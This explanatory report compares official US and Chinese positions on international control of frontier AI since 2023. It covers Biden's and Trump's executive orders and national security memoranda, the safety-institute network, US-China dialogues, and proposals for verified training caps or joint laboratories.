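# US and Chinese official positions on international control of frontier AI since 2023

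## What would international control of frontier AI mean, and what counts as an official position?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The United States and China both backed a definition along these lines in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), endorsed by 28 countries and the European Union, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. What counts as frontier AI changes as the technology improves, and the models that qualified at the time of the summit are now well behind the frontier.

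International control of frontier AI is any arrangement that gives other states, or a common body, a say over how developers build it or how anyone uses it. Such arrangements range from a telephone line between two capitals, which barely qualifies, to a laboratory that several governments run together. Since 2023 the US and Chinese governments have both stated how far they would go. Their positions matter more than most because companies in these two countries build most frontier AI.

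Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable AI models for 2025. American organisations produced 50 of them, Chinese organisations 30 and South Korean ones 5. Companies alone made 87, and universities alone made one. This count is a poor guide to who is furthest ahead, because it also includes models chosen for their citations or historical interest. Computing power is a better guide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its regularly updated *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

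Money explains much of this. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Few organisations can pay that, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese developers also face US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025, though the range is wide.

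The form of international control affects what each government would stand to lose. A cap on the size of models would probably restrict American companies first, because they have the most computing power. A joint laboratory could give Chinese researchers access to machines they cannot now get under American law.

### The ladder of commitment

States could make four kinds of agreement on frontier AI, each requiring governments to give up more than the one before: exchanging information, setting common testing standards, agreeing to limits that each side can check, and pooling development.

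Exchanging information is the least demanding form of international control, and a hotline is the plainest example. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings around such a hotline, modeled on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when the scope stays narrow and both sides see practical value in them. A state that uses a hotline gives up some secrecy, since a warning reveals to a rival that a system has failed and perhaps how.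 The state remains free to decide what to build, but it has no way to find out whether the other side has concealed an incident.

Common testing standards would require more. Experts from both countries would agree on one procedure for testing, for example, whether a model can help an amateur attack a power grid. Each side would run the test on its own models and accept the other's results. The governments have so far discussed a looser arrangement that would not oblige either side to change anything. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in November that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

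Some analysts prefer cooperation without a common standard. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange without negotiations, in which export controls and access to American models would not be up for discussion. Under a true common standard, a government could no longer decide alone what counts as dangerous. It would also have to reveal some of its testing methods. For example, a good test of hacking ability shows a rival which attacks the testers fear.

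Under agreed limits, a state accepts that it may not build certain models. The usual example is a verified cap on training runs, the long computations that turn data into a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require parties to ban every training run above a set threshold. Inspectors would verify that the code for permitted runs used only techniques on an approved list, and a technical body could order a pause if monitoring found worrying abilities. A party that discovered a run above the threshold would have to report it and halt it.

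*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Seismographs in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but a training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre. The paper therefore deals mainly with how Washington and Beijing could detect each other's hidden violations. It does not address how a government should respond to a violation it detects. Under such an agreement, each country would give up the freedom to build the strongest model it can and the privacy of its data centres, where companies keep commercial secrets and armed forces may keep military ones.

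At the top step, pooling, states develop frontier AI together and share computing power, staff, models or decisions. The obvious form is a joint laboratory. A state that joins one gives up exclusive possession of what it helps to make and can no longer decide alone when to train or release a model. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put it under an international authority.

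### What a joint project could look like

Published designs differ on how much members would share and whether anyone else could keep building frontier AI. The best-known label is "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes members splitting the cost of building and running a large computing cluster, and possibly of next-generation chip factories. One version would train frontier models. Another would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research, which is much easier for a government to endorse and does not require it to share frontier AI.

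*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a far stricter design, in which only one highly secure facility in the world could develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition but roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. Member states would ban training runs elsewhere above a suggested threshold of 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), and would lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban within member states, and export controls on chips would press other countries to comply. The United States and China could champion the project together, perhaps on neutral ground such as Singapore. All members would share the benefits, but the most sensitive research might stay with a smaller group.

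Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. Their plan also depends on the step below it. *Taking control*, a set of policy proposals also published in 2023, pairs the consortium with a global cap on computing power so that researchers at MAGIC can work without racing outside developers. A government that will not accept inspectors has therefore already rejected this kind of pooling, whatever its view of joint laboratories.

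Pooling need not include both powers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* calls for a project with a legal or practical monopoly on AGI, modeled on Intelsat, the international venture that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would lead it, with a small founding group of democracies. An American official could support that plan and still oppose any joint work with China. Pooling can also be limited to safety research, without building models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) includes, as one option, a joint safety project in which an international staff would study how to make advanced systems reliable and would get access to models by agreement with the companies that own them.

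### How far official statements bind

A government can express a position in a statute or a social media post, but these sources are not equally reliable. The table ranks the main kinds of source from most to least binding.

| Kind of source | What it commits a government to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law, signed presidential memorandum | Law binds everyone it covers; a memorandum binds federal agencies | A later president can cancel a memorandum |
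| Strategy or action plan | Goals for ministries and agencies | Little force until someone writes rules or pays for it |
| Vote in an international body | A public yes or no to a fixed text | UN General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding |
| Agreed text, such as a declaration | The same words as the other signatories | Often vague, usually without penalties |
| Readout (a government's own account of a meeting) | Its version of what happened | The other side may word it differently |
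| Speech | A public statement of priorities | The next speech can drop it |
| Post or interview by an official | The official's own account | No fixed wording, and perhaps no clearance |

Even positions in the top row can change quickly. President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, in October 2024, and President Trump replaced it with his own, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. The order of the middle rows is debatable, since a state that joins a declaration has at least bargained over the words, while it can cast a vote and give up very little. But declarations also leave states plenty of room to back out. The Bletchley signatories qualified what they would do with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times in about two pages.

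A point that appears in both governments' readouts is fairly safe to treat as agreed, but one that only one government reports may be no more than that government's hope. Washington published the September 2026 agreement in a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing issued its own release. The White House website files fact sheets separately from executive orders and memoranda. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and their sentences on AI match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them. Yet the American version has the next talks taking place "by" November and the Chinese version "in" November, and the American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one has "AI".

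Interviews are even weaker evidence of an official position. On 20 November 2026, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His account may well be accurate, but it doesn't specify what taking part means or which decisions count.

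The table's order fits the US better than China. In China the Communist Party stands above the state, so a Party plan or a speech by Xi can lead ministries to act before any law exists. A speech by an American cabinet secretary may reflect little more than the position of that secretary's department.

### Who speaks for each government

In the United States, the President makes the final decision within the executive branch, and a position becomes an instruction when he signs it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (the science office) helps write national AI plans and defends them abroad. The Commerce Department runs export controls on chips. The State Department handles diplomacy and votes at the United Nations. The Treasury, which usually deals with China on economic matters, has become the lead US voice in AI talks between the two countries.

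That is a recent change. When the governments held their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the American chairs were Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the President's security staff. In September 2026, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York as the two sides worked on an alert system for AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes that system. AI is now negotiated alongside tariffs, and either government can trade concessions on AI for concessions on other issues.

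In China, the Party leadership under Xi sets policy. The Premier, who heads the government, presents large initiatives such as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. The Foreign Ministry negotiates and issues readouts. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces rules for domestic AI services, so its officials know better than the diplomats what a promise would mean for Chinese companies. According to the Chinese readout, translated by the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, Foreign Ministry official Yang Tao led the delegation in Geneva, and the Cyberspace Administration, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Party's own foreign affairs office also attended.

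The choice of delegates may indicate how each government saw the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing treated the talks as one more part of the wider relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. An attendance list is weak evidence of motives, but the Chinese readout is consistent with this interpretation. According to the readout, China's delegates used a meeting about AI risk to argue for the United Nations as the main channel of global governance.

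Company executives and academics speak for neither state, however close they are to it.

### Words that change meaning between the capitals

"Governance" is the word most likely to mislead. Chinese officials use "global governance" for the rules and institutions they propose, with the UN at the centre, while American officials since 2025 have used the same phrase for what they reject. "Sharing" is also ambiguous. American officials tend to mean letting friendly countries buy finished American technology, while Chinese officials usually mean open weights (trained models that anyone may download and run) and capacity building (helping developing countries train people and obtain and use AI). Neither kind of sharing includes letting another state help build the next model.

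"Control" can mean at least three things: export controls that keep chips away from a rival, government restraints on developers, and human restraints on AI itself. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump was using the second sense and Xi the third, so they could both be sincere without either agreeing or disagreeing on this point.

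Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Participants found early on that the lack of shared definitions kept them from understanding each other precisely, as one of them recalled at an event that Brookings (2025) transcribed. Each team then wrote its own glossary, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). In February 2025 they turned to AI risk terms. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms, and each wrote its own definitions for nine of them.

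## What did the Biden administration offer other countries, and what did it keep for itself?

President Biden set out his administration's position in two documents, an executive order of October 2023 and NSM-25, his national security memorandum of October 2024. In the year between them, his officials set up an institute to test AI models and a network linking it with similar bodies abroad. The administration was willing to discuss safety principles with any government, including China's, but only allies could also help work out how to test models. It kept the building of frontier AI for American companies, and Biden told his agencies to keep those companies ahead.

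### Safety principles for every country

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its opening statement of policy contains the administration's most open offer to rivals, which was to promote safety and security principles "with other nations, including our competitors". The administration offered allies and partners something more substantial, a joint framework for managing the risks of AI.

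Section 11 of the order, which assigns the work abroad, is narrower. The Secretary of State was to encourage other countries to support voluntary commitments like those American AI companies had already made, and to develop common principles for regulation. The Commerce Department had 270 days to plan how the United States would promote international technical standards on subjects such as terminology, data handling and risk management. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had a year to publish a guide to using AI in global development. Homeland Security was to work with allies to keep AI from disrupting critical infrastructure. Section 11 repeatedly mentions allies and partners but never competitors, so no department had the job of carrying out Biden's promise about competitors.

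The order also required companies to share more information about AI development, mainly with Washington. American companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. That threshold is a hundred times higher than the one suggested in the MAGIC proposal for a worldwide ban, and a company that crossed it only had to file reports. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. He did not offer foreign governments similar information about American training runs.

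### Keeping the lead

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, is more openly competitive. It sets three aims for the government: to "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to use powerful AI for national security, and to work with a wide range of allies and partners to keep building a "stable and responsible framework" for international AI governance.

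The memorandum's public text refers to "strategic competitors" without naming China, and a classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI. The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* described the memorandum as an effort to maintain any American advantage over China and other nations.

Section 3 made it policy to "preserve and expand United States advantages in AI". Biden warned that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government help. To stay ahead, he wanted the United States to have the most advanced chips, the largest data centres and foreign talent. He called it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreigners come and work in the United States, where immigrants had already built much of the AI industry. Foreign scientists could therefore help build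 frontier AI by moving to America, but their governments got no say in the result.

Biden also argued that the American lead was good for other countries, because it would let "like-minded entities" work together against misuse and accidents and stop the unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism. An ally that trusts Washington might accept this argument, but it gives a rival a reason to race harder, since the benefit depends on the rival staying behind.

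The clause on foreign spying (section 3.2) is the most relevant to pooling. According to the White House text, foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American AI advances. Their methods include research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking, according to the same text. Biden ordered intelligence officials to get better at spotting these threats. He also told the committee that reviews foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give outsiders access to training techniques or other proprietary insights.

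The memorandum calls the most sensitive material "critical technical artifacts". AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policy, defines these as information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating or using a model's capabilities. Under current methods, a model's weights always qualify, and its training data and code sometimes do. Members of a joint laboratory would have had to share this material with one another. If a competitor had been a member, the laboratory would also have been the kind of research collaboration that Biden had just listed as a route for theft.

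In Section 5, on international governance, Biden wrote that AI would require "new global norms and coordination mechanisms" and that the United States must help craft them. He wanted those norms to be as consistent as possible with American domestic policy and with texts Washington already supported, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the UN resolution of March 2024. Other countries would in effect be adopting rules close to America's own.

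The same section contains the memorandum's only instruction about talking to rivals. It required the State Department to write a strategy on international norms that included "guidance on engaging with competitors". Biden did not specify what the guidance should recommend, so it could have covered anything from a hotline to a refusal to meet, although the Geneva talks had already taken place that May.

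The deadlines for the tasks that mattered most to other countries all fell after Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025.

| Task in NSM-25 | Time allowed | Due by |
|---|---|---|
| Review of intelligence priorities, to spot foreign threats to US AI | 90 days | 22 January 2025 |
| Strategy on international norms, with guidance on competitors | 120 days | 21 February 2025 |
| Study of developing AI jointly with allies | 150 days | 23 March 2025 |
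| List of weak points in the AI supply chain | 180 days | 22 April 2025 |

Agencies could have finished their work early, and the memorandum stayed in force after Biden left. But officials with a different view of international rules would have taken over any work still under way in January.

### Joint testing with allies

The US AI Safety Institute was a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. NSM-25 made the institute the government's main contact with private AI developers. Its staff would test frontier models before and after release to check whether they could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, or carry out malicious actions on their own. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency ran classified tests of models' hacking ability.

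All of this was voluntary. AGORA's copy gives the institute 180 days to test at least two unreleased models, "subject to private sector cooperation". The institute could not make American companies hand over their models, so it could hardly promise foreign partners access to them. Biden also directed that the results go to the President's national security adviser, other agencies as appropriate, and the company that made the model, but did not list foreign institutes.

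Cooperation with those institutes ran through a separate network, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and were potential members, but Kenya took the final spot.

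Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out that China was not a member of the network, although it had attended the Bletchley summit. The founders evidently did not choose members by their importance to frontier AI, since they included Kenya, which has no frontier developers, and left out China, which has several. The network was meant to make advanced models safer, but it had no channel to China, which builds most of the advanced models made outside the United States.

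The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as chair. A fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce describes four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. The US government also hoped the network would help avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". This is a practical reason for common standards, since companies that sell worldwide would rather pass one set of tests than a different set in each country.

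Before the meeting, the American and British institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre had led a first joint testing exercise. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in the material supplied. Meta had published the weights, so the testers needed no special access, and none of the topics involved weapons or hacking. The exercise showed that small differences in method can change the results, so the members were still some way from a common standard.

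The U.S. Department of Commerce also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fraud and impersonation using AI-generated material. Over a third came from foundations and a fund set up by philanthropies and AI developers. The total is less than a three-thousandth of the cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre, and too little to develop a frontier model.

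The same fact sheet announced a taskforce for the more sensitive subjects, including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional military capabilities. Its members came only from US departments and agencies. Commerce described the taskforce's purpose as keeping America's lead and preventing adversaries from misusing American innovation.

Both the institute and the network still exist under new names. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and look for malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.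 By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISSI is in poor shape. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings on particular models. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some work continues. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covered a new test of how much models help with risky chemistry, and in late November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure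 advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to put the center into law.

The network has done better. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members dropped the word "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes what followed. The same ten members, including the United States, met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good testing practice, which builds on a NIST document. China is still not a member.

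### Did anything go beyond common testing?

At least in its wording, NSM-25 offered some countries a role in developing AI. In section 4.1(h), Biden wrote that the government must "invest in and proactively enable" joint development and deployment of AI with "select allies and partners". He gave the Defense Department 150 days to study whether this was feasible, and asked it to include possible partner countries, ideas for joint projects, and existing agreements to build on. In a nearby clause, he told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to consider barriers to sharing AI models with allies when they reviewed their own rules.

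This clause counts as pooling, the top step on the ladder of commitment, so the Biden administration did not rule out joint development altogether. But the clause is weak evidence that the administration was ready to pool frontier AI. It is in the part of the memorandum about using AI for national security, and the Pentagon was in charge. A shared tool for analysing satellite images would have satisfied it. Biden committed no money, named no partner and did not mention training frontier models together.

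The Biden administration could not easily have pooled frontier AI with even its closest allies, because the government did not own any. It would have had to persuade or compel the private companies that did. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, compares NSM-25 with its successor. In it, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, observes that America's security agencies depend on computing power and models that private companies built.

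The clause was also meant to help the United States compete. Biden introduced it by noting that allies give the United States significant advantages over competitors. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, likewise argued that a larger American-led coalition would be essential for keeping up with China. Developing AI with allies in order to beat China makes a joint project with China less likely.

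In a smaller provision, Biden told the National Science Foundation to keep distributing computing power to researchers who could not otherwise get it, including "trusted international collaborators". This was sharing, but with individual researchers and on American terms, and its stated aim was to keep AI research in the United States competitive.

Agreed limits, the third step, are harder to find. In section 5 of NSM-25, Biden cited the treaties against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as precedents for American leadership. The nuclear and chemical regimes rely on international inspectors, but Biden did not propose inspecting AI developers. He instructed agencies to advance "international agreements" without asking for a cap on training or a way to verify one. He did not propose an international agency for AI in either document.

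### What Trump revoked

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in a single line of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duties on large models and for the pledge to promote safety principles with competitors. In another order that month, Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

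That review covered NSM-25, because Biden had written it to fulfil one of the order's requirements. It nevertheless remained in place for more than 16 months, until Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, as EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) reported.

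## What does the Trump administration reject, and what does it leave open?

The Trump administration refuses to let any international body govern AI, and its officials have repeated this at the United Nations, in New Delhi, at the G20 and in Shenzhen. They have not refused to talk to other governments, including China's, or to work with them on technical standards. The refusal has broadened since early 2025, when Vice President JD Vance still wanted international rules, provided they were light. Until June 2026, the refusal rested mostly on speeches and a published plan.

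### From Paris to New Delhi

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. Unlike Biden's order, Trump's contains no tasks for diplomats and no offer to other countries.

Vance took the message abroad on 11 February, at an AI summit in Paris whose closing statement the United States declined to sign. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and he objected to European rules that burden American technology companies. He promised that American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship, and he warned governments against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, plainly meaning China. Yet he called for international regulatory regimes that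 would foster AI instead of strangling it, so at that point the administration objected more to the content of international rules than to their existence.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy. The diplomacy pillar is mostly about selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from rivals. It also has a short passage on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, including the UN, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards. The AI Action Plan says that too many of these bodies have backed burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition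 and surveillance.

Under the plan, the State and Commerce Departments would respond by using American seats in these bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The plan therefore left room for international discussion of AI rules.

Washington's tone hardened in September 2025. On 24 September, Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the Security Council that the UN General Assembly had set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governing it the month before, according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".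 The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes his statement and describes the dialogue's first session the next day, where delegates gave their views on AI's social and economic effects.

Neither the UN's new panel nor its dialogue can make rules for any country, so Kratsios was rejecting powers they did not have, perhaps because he feared they would acquire them. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the United States had taken a different tone in earlier debates on the Council's role.

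Kratsios also proposed an alternative. He wanted American AI to become the world's benchmark and offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported that Washington preferred to work with like-minded nations. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised the speech for making clear that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States would lead in AI "in perpetuity".

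American diplomats soon repeated this position at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), written for the committee on 27 October, called efforts to control AI through "the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive. On 20 February 2026 Kratsios, leading the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi, again "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he spoke shortly before the leaders' joint statement was due. He argued that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control".

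### What NSPM-11 orders

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that binds his security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Department of War (the Pentagon), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It deals mainly with how they obtain and use AI, and it has four pillars:

- Adoption. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff without delay.
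- Adaptation. They should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and may build their own systems where security or the mission rules out a commercial one.
- Assurance. The AI they use must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No company or adversary may be able to disable, degrade or substantially modify a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
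- Accountability. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for following these rules.

The assurance pillar grew out of a dispute with the American AI developer Anthropic. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The rule on disabling systems covers companies and adversaries, so it does not literally apply to an allied government or a joint laboratory. But since Trump will not let an American supplier restrict a military system, he would probably not give foreign partners a veto over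 one.

Trump's stated aim was "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He did not repeat Biden's argument that an American lead would benefit other countries, and he did not say how large a lead would be enough. The aim of an enduring advantage makes joint development with a rival especially hard to justify, because sharing the most advanced models would end that advantage.

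#### Guarding models from theft

Section 4(c) deals with the security of American models. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence chief and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. Together they could share intelligence on threats, stage mock attacks, vet employees and do security research. The government could also help protect data centres and give AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors already receive.

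The section singles out "malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A rival can do this without stealing the weights if it has enough access to ask the model a great many questions and record the answers. Measures against distillation therefore tend to limit who may use a model and how much, which conflicts with sharing even finished products with people Washington does not trust.

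#### Other countries in the memorandum

Only section 4(e) mentions allies. In it, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize studying foreign AI that threatens American national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". The State Department must then write a strategy for engaging allies and partners on these threats, and share the findings "as appropriate". Neither task has a deadline. Allies would receive intelligence about other countries' AI under this clause, but it doesn't promise them access to American models.

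The list of things to study includes foreign "AI governance and policies", so American intelligence agencies must watch other countries' AI rules as a possible threat. Because Trump did not limit the task to adversaries, it could cover a Chinese industrial plan or a strict European law that hurt American companies.

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| International rules for AI | State Department to write a strategy on norms | No task |
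| Rivals | Guidance on engaging with competitors | Intelligence on foreign AI and AI policies that pose a threat |
| Building AI with allies | Pentagon to study joint development | No task |
| Sharing with allies | Agencies to consider barriers to sharing models | State Department to share intelligence findings "as appropriate" |
| Testing AI for security risks | Civilian institute leads, if companies cooperate | Pentagon, NSA and intelligence chief write the methods |

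Section 4(f) of the memorandum calls for "joint AI data and model exchanges" only among American security agencies, so it does not provide for pooling with other countries.

Trump also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance", which probably included any advice the State Department had written on engaging with competitors. A classified annex to the new memorandum was due by early September 2026 and may cover other states in more detail.

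Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that its support for civil liberties is only nominal. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect security agencies, including the principle that humans stay accountable for military AI. His judgment is reasonable for those agencies but does not extend to foreign policy. Vinh Nguyen, writing alongside him, points out that Biden pressed for shared international norms, while Trump's approach brings testing inside the security agencies. Foreign testing institutes would find it harder to work with the NSA than with a civilian standards body.

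### From the G20 to Shenzhen

In 2026 the United States chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes China. Washington used a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September to promote its position. Ministers from Japan, Germany, France, India, South Korea and other members attended, along with Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*.

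Ahead of the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Washington also asked them to avoid new rules of their own, according to *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (Geo News, 2026). American officials warned in particular against an "FDA for AI", a system of approval before release like the one the US Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (IANS, 2026) reports that they objected because it would delay new products.

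The second request is hard to reconcile with the first, because if each country should control its own AI policy, it may choose to approve models before release. TVBS's *G20科技會議 美敦促各國少干預AI規範* reported, citing a Reuters story, that Kratsios also urged members to adopt a set of "Carolina Principles". The administration was using an international body to spread a common approach to AI, much as the Action Plan had told US diplomats to do.

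Three weeks later, on 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, which he renamed super intelligence. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the speech with those of other leaders that week. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted a "coalition of the independents" to pool computing power and build a shared open-source frontier model. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was closer to Trump's position and warned that state control of AI would let governments limit what others may create.

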